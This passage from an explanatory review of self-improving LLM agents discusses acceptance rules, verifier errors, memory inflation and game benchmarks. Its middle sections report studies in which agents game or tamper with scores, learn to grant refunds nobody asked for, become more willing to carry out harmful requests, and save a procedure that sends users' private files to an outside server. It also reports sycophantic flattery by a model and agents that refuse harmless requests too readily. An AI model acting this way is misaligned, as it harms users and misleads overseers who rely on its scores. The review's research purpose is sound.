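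The selection sets may explain much of the difference. With 16 tasks, a candidate must show a measured gain of at least five tasks, or 31 points, to pass McNemar's test. In eight runs of 20 rounds on TREC, two candidates passed with the small model and one with the larger model. With 64 tasks, the test trailed greedy acceptance by less on TREC, about 4 and 6 points, and led it by almost 4 points on GSM8K. A strict rule may therefore do well in SAGE's loop if SAGE's selection sets are large enough, but Wang and colleagues don't report how large they were.

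The experiments also differed in how much there was to gain. Hu and Tang's loops began with one-sentence instructions, and on TREC the first few rewrites brought large improvements. A strict rule that rejects those rewrites can't easily recover the lost gains later. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, rejecting everything was as good as any other policy. ZayxShawn's second experiment was an extreme case of this, with no real gains available.

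Greedy acceptance may also have been a weaker baseline in ZayxShawn's experiments. In Hu and Tang's runs, each instruction kept the score from its first evaluation, so an incumbent that had scored high by luck was hard to replace. PACE's procedure re-evaluates the incumbent for every candidate. If the greedy agents did this too, an incumbent could not keep a lucky score, and a new candidate could win more easily. That would help explain why greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run in ZayxShawn's experiments and only about two in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 tasks.

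An edit to a long skill document, unlike a new version of a short instruction, can fix one procedure and damage another. In several of SAGE's benchmarks, the agent also takes many steps, each of which can go wrong by chance. Hu and Tang expect the winner's curse to be larger when runs vary more, but they didn't test long agent tasks. SAGE's advantage may be real for these agents.

However, the evidence for SAGE is harder to assess. The paper gives no error bars or number of repetitions, and doesn't report the values of λ, α and τ. Wang and colleagues tuned these values on tasks outside the test set, a step that greedy acceptance doesn't have. The tables also leave out the agents' scores before any edits and the number of edits each rule adopted. If greedy acceptance had made some documents worse, a rule could have beaten it by adopting almost no edits.

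The test sets seem to have been small. With DeepSeek-V4, eight of the ten final scores for SkillOpt and SAGE match a whole number of tasks out of 82. If there were 82 tasks, the rise from 34.15% to 48.78% on LiveMath is from 28 tasks to 40, and SAGE's lead on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, is two tasks. Many of the individual leads could be chance. Chance alone would be much less likely to put SAGE ahead in all 20 settings, although these share benchmarks and are not independent.

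Hu and Tang's study is better evidence about the rules and tasks it tested. Its comparison of the pilot-based rule with greedy acceptance was large enough to detect an average improvement of about 3 points in most cases, so it would probably have detected a lead as large as SAGE's 8.7 points. A fair test of SAGE would run both loops several times from the same starting document and report every adoption. Until someone runs that test, developers have good reason to count broken tasks, but not to expect a stricter rule to add 9 points.

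### Keeping the versions that lose

An agent can keep the candidates it rejects. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agents, produced by four improvement methods, eight times each on every task. All 16 solved some tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight attempts, but they also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had solved at least once. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks in this way. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because an agent that solves a task only occasionally can easily fail it eight times. But the losses also had recognisable causes, such as the agent stopping before it had finished the work.

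These results support the concern about broken tasks raised in SAGE, but not necessarily the remedy proposed there. When the researchers replayed the decisions about which versions to keep, stricter rules sometimes discarded useful ones. When they developed versions further, the highest-scoring one did not lead to the largest average improvement in any of their four groups of agents. A version with a lower score may therefore be a better starting point.

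Some systems go further and adopt every change. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) keeps each new set of skills the model writes, on the grounds that any rule based on a few noisy runs will sometimes make the wrong choice. The model can read all the earlier versions and their results, so it can undo a harmful edit. In all six runs, the final skills scored higher on the validation tasks than no skills at all, and in four they scored at least as high as any earlier version. However, six runs are too few to establish whether the method would also recover from a seriously harmful edit. SkillX also adopts changes without testing whether they improve performance, though it does check the structure of its skill library, according to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026).

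### Measuring the gain on fresh tasks

Whatever rule the agent uses, it can measure how much it has improved by running its first and latest versions on tasks not used for selection, so that luck during selection can't inflate the result. The travel agent could set aside 64 requests at the beginning and use them only for this comparison.

Hu and Tang calculated what this check would have achieved in 151 runs with 16 selection tasks. The loops' own reports overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight). With 64 fresh tasks, the average overstatement disappeared and the typical error fell to 5.7 points. The check takes 128 evaluations, 64 for each version, while the loop uses 1,280 to test its candidates.

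An error of almost 6 points is still large, since the average true gain in these runs was 6.2. The error comes from the noise of testing on only 64 tasks. If the two versions have different results on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the measured gain is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 500 tasks.

Hu and Tang also tried to correct the reports without new tasks, by estimating from the loop's own results how much of each winner's lead was luck. This removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The method can't correct for luck the incumbent accumulates on a reused selection set, because that luck affects the measured gains of all the candidates together.

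A small set of fresh tasks is less useful when the selection set is large. With 256 selection tasks, the loops' own reports had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the check on 64 fresh tasks. The fresh tasks also become another selection set if the agent checks every new version on them and returns to an older one whenever the result is poor.

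## When the agent scores itself or influences its score

Testing on fresh tasks removes the luck from a measured gain, but a verifier that misjudges certain bookings will misjudge them on fresh requests too. So far, the travel agent has mostly had a reliable program to check its bookings. Many agents depend on less reliable checks, such as customers' ratings, another model's opinion or their own judgment of their work.

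### Errors that more trials don't remove

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of the travel agent's successful runs but also 20% of its failed ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is on average

m = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time therefore measures a 62% success rate. After 10,000 runs, the standard error is only half a percentage point, but the estimate is still around 62%.

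This error does limited harm in an A/B test if it affects both strategies equally. The better strategy still gets the higher score on average, but the measured difference shrinks to 70% of its true size. For example, true rates of 60% and 65% are measured as 62% and 65.5%. With random assignment, the agent needs about 2,950 requests per strategy to detect the difference reliably, compared with 1,470 when the verifier makes no mistakes.

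The error is more dangerous when the verifier favours one strategy. Suppose the verifier is a model that reads the agent's closing message, and the candidate is an instruction to end every booking with a confident checklist. The checklist takes up attention the agent needs for the search, so it makes slightly worse bookings, but the verifier finds them more convincing. (These numbers are invented.)

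| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Successful runs that pass | 90% | 95% |
| Failed runs that pass | 20% | 40% |
| Measured success rate | 62% | 70% |

The candidate is five points worse but measures as eight points better. With 20 requests for each strategy, greedy acceptance adopts it about 65% of the time. This rises to 88% with 100 requests, and with 1,000 the agent almost always adopts it. A stricter acceptance rule doesn't help either, because McNemar's test and the betting test limit the risk of adopting a candidate whose *measured* success rate is no better, and this candidate's measured rate is better.

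### Where the score comes from

A verifier is independent of the agent to the extent that their mistakes have different causes. The table lists the usual sources of feedback, from most to least independent.

| Source of the score | Example for the travel agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | A program compares the booking with the request | It misses whatever nobody programmed it to check |
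| Outcome in the world | The customer takes the flight, cancels or complains | Outcomes arrive late and also depend on other things, such as strikes |
| Human rating | The customer gives one to five stars | People may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one |
| Another model's judgement | A second model reads the trajectory | Both models may hold the same false belief |
| The agent's own judgement | The agent reports whether it succeeded | The misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also hide it |

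This order is only a rough guide. A program check loses its independence if the agent writes it or has permission to change it. An independent check also isn't necessarily accurate. A crude program can make more mistakes than a good model, although its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the agent's.

Real-world outcomes can be hard to measure even when nobody has manipulated them. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a website to make people use it more. Nobody can observe directly whether a change raised average use across all visitors. The agent has only noisy measurements from an experiment, so it will count some wrong decisions as successes.

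### When checking is easier than finding

Self-judgement works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. The travel agent can likewise check a flight against the calendar, but it has no such test for whether the customer would have preferred to pay 20 euros more and leave after breakfast.

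Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

The same models had much more trouble with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on expert knowledge. On the multiple-choice part, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 11% to 13.5%. It corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 8.5%, losing more than three quarters of the right answers it had started with. Some of its new right answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right can't reliably score its own runs.

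In BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the models tended to improve more on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). The ratings of how easy each task was to check came from other models, so this figure is only indicative. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether starting over would have helped as much as revising.

It isn't clear that stronger models will solve this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors, because the errors strong models still make are deeper. The results from Stav and colleagues only partly fit this finding. On open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five models, corrected 9% of its wrong answers, while the others corrected 14% to 24%. This pattern did not appear on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Pro corrected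 all of its mistakes on SAT.

Some well-known successes of agents that reflect on their work are not evidence that agents can judge themselves. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points out that Reflexion turns an external score into written reflections. The agent only has to work out why it failed, because the score already shows whether it did.

### Inflated scores in a memory

An agent's wrong judgement does more damage if the agent stores it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and keep both in memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 54%. (The procedure for determining the right answers differed somewhat, so these figures don't rank the models.)

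In a memory with 300 of Haiku's answers, 144 had a passing grade, but only 15 of those were correct. So at least 45% of the wrong answers had passed, compared with the 31% reported for the same model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At either rate, an agent that relied on its passing grades would be relying mostly on wrong answers.

Asadolahi and colleagues studied the effect of such grades over time by testing an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved four similar earlier cases along with the grades it had given them. It gave passing grades to 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when all four retrieved cases were sound, and 61% when all four were wrong but had passing grades.

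These figures allow a simple model of the feedback loop. If p is the share of trusted cases that are wrong, the agent's error rate is roughly e = 0.32 + 0.38p. Among the new cases it decides to trust, the share of wrong ones is then

q = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

With a clean memory, the error rate is 32%, and 28% of the next trusted cases are wrong. Once 28% of the trusted cases in memory are wrong, the error rate rises to 43%, and 39% of the next trusted cases are wrong. The share of trusted cases that are wrong levels off at about 45%. In the actual memory, it was 42%.

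The match is less impressive than it looks because the formula's numbers came from the same runs. The link between bad memories and mistakes is also a correlation. Unusual questions might be harder to answer and lead the agent to retrieve worse cases. Asadolahi and colleagues found the link separately among easy, medium and hard questions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

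The agent still answered slightly more questions correctly with its inflated grades (54.0%) than without any memory (52.4%). An agent can therefore improve even when much of what it has learned is wrong.

### How selection exploits a flawed score

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the intended goal. It doesn't require a plan to cheat, because selection alone can produce it. Suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse. The verifier also has tastes, which add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with so many tasks that luck plays no role, the measured gains have a standard deviation of

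√(3² + 4²) = 5 points

The winner leads the average candidate by 1.03 × 5 = 5.2 points. Only 9/25 of this lead, or 1.9 points, is real, and the other 3.3 points come from the verifier's biases. A lead due to luck would disappear on fresh tasks, but these 3.3 points remain as long as the same verifier does the scoring.

In this example the agent still improves a little. If the changes that raise the verifier's score also tend to harm customers, the agent can get steadily worse. Pattern extraction adds to the effect, since the lessons recommend whatever the high-scoring trajectories have in common. After a few rounds, the agent deliberately adds the features that raise the score, which earlier appeared only by chance.

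In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed how this can happen in customer service. Their simulated agent remembered its earlier conversations and the customers' ratings. For about 50 rounds, its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 it was offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for. This was a single simulation with an older model, but it shows that one highly rated mistake can be enough to teach an agent a bad strategy.

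Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory made a shortcut look successful. In one, a medical agent remembered that reassurance had gone well, and advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of the time followed the harmful shortcut in 72% of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 51%. The memories were designed to mislead, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

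The problem also occurs in agents that repeatedly rewrite code to make it faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports thousands of runs with three frontier models, with some realistic tasks hidden from the agent. It describes reward hacking as a central failure of these systems, because an agent can raise an easily computed score while its results on the realistic tasks stay the same or get worse. Some models go further and tamper with the score itself. According to *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated reflection was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini game their tasks without being trained to do so.

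### A favourable A/B test of a worse model

People can make the same mistake when they run the test themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

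OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

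Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

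This update changed the model's weights, but an agent that edits its own prompts could fail in the same way. Users probably did prefer the new model during the A/B test, and OpenAI had measured that preference instead of what was good for them. There is no sign that the test was too small or that the result was due to chance. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have revealed more if it had also measured something other than approval.

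### When success goes up and safety goes down

An accurate score can still leave out something important. Most self-improving agents keep whatever helps them complete tasks, but completing a task is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven different models learn from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. After learning, every model carried out more of the harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o went from complying with 37% of the requests to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%.

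To test whether a longer prompt alone weakens a model's caution, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with neutral text of the same length. The experiment used ReasoningBank, and GPT-4o complied with 51% of the requests when given the lessons and 38% when given the neutral text. The content of the lessons therefore seems to matter. Each lesson was harmless, but almost all described how to get something done and hardly any covered when to stop.

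Part of the decline in safety may come from greater skill, since an incompetent agent can look safe in such a test because it fails at harmful tasks. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had become unsafe after learning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, 39% of them were mainly due to lessons that corrected formatting errors in the agent's commands. Those errors had previously kept it from finishing.

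Other ways of improving an agent have had similar effects. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent strategies drawn from its own earlier work, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a system searching for a better workflow for programming tasks settled on generating three answers and combining them into one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% with this seemingly harmless workflow, and the combining step sometimes chose a detailed harmful answer over a vague one. Models whose weights were updated by training on tasks they had invented themselves also became less safe, and additional safety training only partly restored the safety of one of them.

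Harm can also pass from one user's task to another's. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a project's private configuration files to an outside server and to save this procedure as the standard. Much later, someone else asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends that person's private files too. Without the saved procedure, the agent would have handled the second request safely.

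Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including SkillOpt. All of them saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into new, harmless tasks. The agents became better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations and did more harm on malicious tasks in 17. Anyone who looked only at success on harmless tasks would have adopted most of these changes. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far larger share than most agents would meet.

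These studies belong to a fast-growing field. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also lists research on attackers who plant false experiences in an agent's memory and on unsafe habits that spread between agents.

### Hidden scores and independent evidence

An agent can't easily tune its work to a test it never sees. In the study of code agents, comparing the visible score with results on hidden tasks showed that some gains weren't real. The Hippo example suggests that hiding the correct answers from the lesson writer may also improve the lessons. But using a hidden score to choose which candidates to keep gradually leaks information about the hidden test, so the final measurement still needs separate tasks.

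Having another model judge the agent's answers, instead of the agent itself, helps less than one might expect. Asadolahi and colleagues had several judges regrade Haiku's answers and measured how closely each judge's verdicts matched the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.29, and its mistakes tended to fall on the answers that Haiku had overrated. A panel of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes did no better, and when all three agreed they were right only 21% of the time. The two strongest judges' errors were correlated at 0.69, so the panel was hardly more informative than one of them.

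A verifier that looked up evidence for each answer reached 0.76. It withdrew the passing grade from 123 of the 129 wrong answers that had one, and from none of the 15 correct ones. Unlike the judges here, the two reviewers in EDV made nearly independent mistakes, although they were also models. The EDV reviewers could read full trajectories and written rules, whereas the judges here had to rely mostly on knowledge from training. The information available to a judge may therefore matter more than its capability.

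For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used simple program checks that didn't require the right answer. The checks flagged a query if it crashed, took too long, returned nothing, gave different results when repeated, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question and so probably came from another case. The system then removed the passing grade from flagged cases. The checks missed many wrong queries, but 90% of those they flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries.

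A check like this doesn't have to find every mistake. If removing a bad case brings a gain g and removing a good one causes a loss h, the check helps whenever the share of flagged cases that are wrong exceeds

h / (g + h)

This is 50% when the gain and loss are equal in size. With the corrected grades, the agent answered 56.9% of the questions correctly, 2.9 percentage points more than with its own grades. The lead was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

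### Auditing and correcting the verifier

When there is no independent check, people can label a sample of runs and compare their labels with the verifier's. Mao and colleagues had three people label 450 trajectories without knowing which method had produced them. The model they used as an independent judge agreed with the majority label 93.6% of the time, about as often as two of the people agreed with each other (93.8%).

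That is a good result, but the remaining 6% could still reverse a five-point difference if most of the errors favoured one strategy. An audit should include runs from both strategies and count false passes and false failures separately. It needs about 250 failed runs for each strategy to estimate a false-pass rate of around 20% to within five points.

With the results of an audit, the agent can correct its measured success rate. If the verifier passes a share s of successes and a share f of failures, the true rate is

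p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the travel agent's incumbent, this gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, and for the candidate with the checklist, (0.7025 − 0.40)/0.55 = 55%. Both are correct. If the agent had audited only the incumbent and used the same error rates for the candidate, its estimate for the candidate would have been 72%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected 70.25%.

The formula is unreliable when the verifier is very poor. On BIRD, s was 0.90 and f was 0.76, so the agent would divide by s − f, or 0.14, and a one-point error in the measured rate would become an error of about seven points in the corrected rate.

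Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use labelled runs to decide when to stop a run that is going badly. A verifier scores each step, and their method calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

Mₜ = P(scores up to step t | failure) / P(scores up to step t | success)

The method stops the run when this ratio exceeds a threshold, which is based on how high the ratio climbed in labelled runs that succeeded. With at least 59 such runs, the method can guarantee with 95% confidence that it will stop no more than 5% of runs that would have succeeded. In tests with three agents on six datasets, it controlled these false alarms better than the alternatives and caught more failures. On one dataset, an agent kept up to 90% of its accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

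This guarantee applies only to runs like those in the labelled sample. Each time the agent adopts a new strategy, its runs may differ from the labelled ones, and the threshold may need new labels. The 5% limit applies to successful runs that the method stops. To keep failures out of its memory, an agent needs to limit the opposite error, which is letting failed runs continue. Sadhuka and colleagues say the same technique can do this.

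If nobody can label the agent's decisions, it may still be possible to bound how many were right. For each change the agent has adopted, Cho and colleagues collect evidence for and against it with bets like those in the travel agent's earlier test. In a simple version with one bet against each change, the upper limit on the share of good changes is the average of

max(1 − (E − 1)/9, 0)

where E is the final wealth of the bet against a change, starting from 1. Suppose the agent has adopted ten changes. Three bets end at 10 and contribute 0, one ends at 4 and contributes 0.67, and six remain at 1 and contribute 1 each. The limit is then 6.67/10, so at most about 67% of the changes were improvements. (The limit holds on average over many such agents and can be too low for a particular one.) The bets need real measurements, since Cho and colleagues warn that labels filled in by a model can be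 badly biased even when most of them are correct.

### Limits on harm

An acceptance rule can also require that a candidate do no harm. In the coding example from Cho and colleagues, a change counts as correct only if it raises use of the website by at least 10% and doesn't increase crashes. The travel agent could adopt a candidate only if it produces more valid bookings without more refunds or complaints. Similarly, after withdrawing its update, OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B test looks good.

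Harm is often rare, so an ordinary test may easily miss it. If none of 460 test runs causes harm, the true rate could still be about 0.65%, or one run in 150. "No significant increase in complaints" is therefore weak evidence of safety. The agent should set the highest harm rate it can accept and adopt the candidate only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the candidate's harm rate is below that limit. For serious harms this can take thousands of runs. Looking for the harm with tasks designed to provoke it takes fewer.

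Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve, a system that checks skills for harm both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. A model marks the unsafe steps, and the system may only delete or narrow them. In new sessions with one of the agents, this reduced the share of harmless tasks that ended in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed some steps that the agent needed for later work. A second version keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. This version reduced harm almost as much, by 16 percentage points, and lowered success in new sessions by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

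Storing examples of refusals is another possible remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added these to an agent's memory, it carried out fewer harmful requests, but it also completed fewer harmless ones because it refused too readily. A limit on harm therefore needs to come with a count of the ordinary requests the agent refuses.

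## What agents have gained from their own experience

An agent that does better on its fifth attempt than on its first may have learned from the earlier ones. It may also have drawn on its training, since most benchmarks use familiar kinds of software and websites. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 20 newly written text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch rather than working hard leads to promotion.

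### Twenty games with hidden rules

An agent plays each game five times in a row, except the five hardest games, which it plays ten times. It repeats this in three separate trials, each starting with an empty memory. The same actions always have the same results, and a program scores every episode on a scale where 100 is the best result known or estimated to be possible. Ten games stay the same from one episode to the next, while the other ten keep their rules but change their characters, objects or layout. The hardest games count three times as much as the others in all averages.

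Li and colleagues compared six ways of handling experience between episodes. An agent with no memory starts afresh each time, while one with raw histories rereads the full record of earlier episodes. Reflexion, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory write lessons or workflows from that record. EvoTest uses the record to rewrite the agent's main prompt and a small program that keeps track of the game. In the table, "peak" is the score of the best episode in a trial, and "average" covers all episodes.

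| Memory | Kimi K3, peak | Kimi K3, average | Claude Opus 5, peak | Claude Opus 5, average | GPT-5 Mini, peak | GPT-5 Mini, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.9 | 53.4 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 30.5 |
| Raw histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 32.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 28.9 |
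| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 31.8 |

Raw histories raised the average score by 7 to 16 points, depending on the model. The added benefit of extracting lessons is less clear. With Kimi K3, no extraction method beat raw histories on peak or average score, though EvoTest matched their average. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest had the best peak and average. With GPT-5 Mini, Reflexion had the best peak, and raw histories had the best average.

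Average scores are better evidence of learning than peak scores, which make the methods look more alike than they are. An agent without memory can't learn between episodes, but with Claude Opus 5 its peak was 17 points above its average, because the peak is its luckiest attempt. With the same model, Agent Workflow Memory had a lower peak than the agent without memory, and its average was only 1.2 points higher. Agent Workflow Memory ignores failures, which may be a handicap in games where most of the early information comes from them.

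Li and colleagues suggest that raw histories did well because the agent could recheck the evidence and revise its conclusions. In the game GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. One agent using EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its prompt later included a rule against ever combining gems of the second or third tier, most of which it hadn't tried. The agent scored 46 in the first episode, 81 in the second, and 83 in each of the next three. Li and colleagues note that this case doesn't prove extraction caused the overall difference. Another agent, which could look back at its earlier episodes, also stopped combining high-tier gems after a failure and scored 426 out of a possible 791.

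The choice of harness also had a large effect. OpenCode, a harness built for coding agents, lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. With it, Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 50.2, better than either did with any of the six methods. But GPT-5 Mini averaged only 22.3 with OpenCode, 8 points less than with no memory. A weak model may not use so much freedom well. Claude Opus 5 averaged an even higher 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex, though the comparison can't show which feature of a harness helped.

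With OpenCode, the 11 models' peak scores ranged from 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini to 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen 3.8 Max gained 25.2 points between its first and last few episodes, more than the 23.0 gained by Claude Opus 5.5, which started higher.

Some models repeated actions that had worked without learning why they worked. In the game Poisoner, players choose dishes for a king and learn his tastes from what he accepts. GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu in several episodes, even though the king sometimes refused it. Li and colleagues measured this effect more generally by comparing games that stayed the same with versions that changed between episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points.

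### Students and agents

Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 college students play each game, with extra pay for the highest scores. The best player of each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, higher than any agent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came closest with 81.8.

This comparison favours the students because the 84.3 comes from choosing the best of more than 20 people after seeing their scores, while each agent's figure is an average over three trials. The average student peaked at 43.6, below every agent set-up in the study except GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode. Even the best students averaged 53.5 over all their episodes, compared with 62.3 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. So a few people found very good strategies that the agents missed, but the agents were more consistent.

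The study also suggests that agents explore too little. In games that stayed the same, action sequences in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents running Claude Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). That difference has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The students were also chosen for their high peak scores, which makes new personal bests more likely, and some of the agents had no memory, so they couldn't detect that they were repeating themselves.

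The game logs are more persuasive than these averages because they show agents dropping options they had never tried. But people did something similar. In a game about working out a machine's rules, the two best students ran 40 and 17 tests in the first episode and none in the last. Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to search for the rules and got full marks in its fourth and fifth episodes.

### When written lessons beat raw records

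Allard, Teinturier and colleagues found in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) that lessons drawn from past attempts worked better than raw records of them. Their agent ran on GPT-5-mini and operated a simulated phone with 12 apps from the Gaia2 benchmark. It attempted 244 tasks once each and wrote a lesson after every one. One lesson was that if the agent has only the names of the people it should email, it should look up their addresses before opening the email tool. Another model then chose 20 lessons for each of 76 new tasks, which involved the same apps but different people, files and appointments.

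| What the agent had in its prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No experience | 48.3% |
| Raw trajectories | 46.4% |
| Lessons and examples from ExpeL | 50.9% |
| 20 lessons chosen by a model | 56.1% |
| The same, but only lessons from failures | 58.9% |
| The same, but only lessons from successes | 49.9% |

The agent also became more reliable. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8 points for tasks that required several actions and by 11 points for search tasks.

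The gain of 7.8 points over no experience is probably too high, because Allard and colleagues tried five numbers of lessons on the same test tasks and this was the best result, with 20 lessons. The other four scored between 49.4% and 53.8%. All five were better than no experience, so the lessons probably did help, but by less than 7.8 points. ExpeL also learned from fewer tasks than the new method. Lessons from failures did better overall than lessons from successes only because of 28 search tasks, where they led by about 20 points. On the other tasks they were 2 points behind.

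On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, the success rate rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%. The lessons also made the agent about 40% more expensive to run on Gaia2. When the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded, it was right 70% of the time, and its success rate on new tasks fell to 51.2%.

Allard and colleagues also let the agent use its lessons while it was still collecting them, as it would in most real work. It did better on the tasks it was learning from, but its lessons were less useful later, with a success rate of 50.7% on the new tasks. This may be because an agent with good advice makes fewer of the basic mistakes that others could learn from.

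Prompt length may be one reason why lessons won on phone tasks while raw records did so well in the games. On search tasks, the lead of lessons over raw records grew to 24 points when the prompt contained 40 experiences, which is where long prompts start to cause the model trouble. In the games, the agent never had more than nine earlier episodes to read. But lessons led on phone tasks even with fewer experiences, so length can't be the whole explanation. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5 Mini had its best average in the games with raw records.

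The new phone tasks also involved different people and files, so most of an old trajectory was irrelevant, which should favour lessons over raw histories. But half of the games also changed between episodes, and in those Claude Opus 5 still improved fastest with raw histories, gaining 2.9 points per episode compared with 2.7 with Reflexion and 2.1 with ReasoningBank.

The best-fitting explanation is that agents need to revise their early conclusions more in some tasks than in others. A model already knows roughly how email and calendars work, so its first lesson about an app's quirk is likely to be right. In a game with strange rules, the first explanation is often wrong, and the agent needs the original record to correct it. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither varied this factor on its own. A direct test would use both kinds of task and give agents the same experiences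 in three forms: lessons, raw records, and lessons with links to the records.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. The system, AIDE², therefore changes much more than the notes in an agent's memory. The researchers work for Weco AI, which develops AIDE², so they are reporting results about their own company's product.

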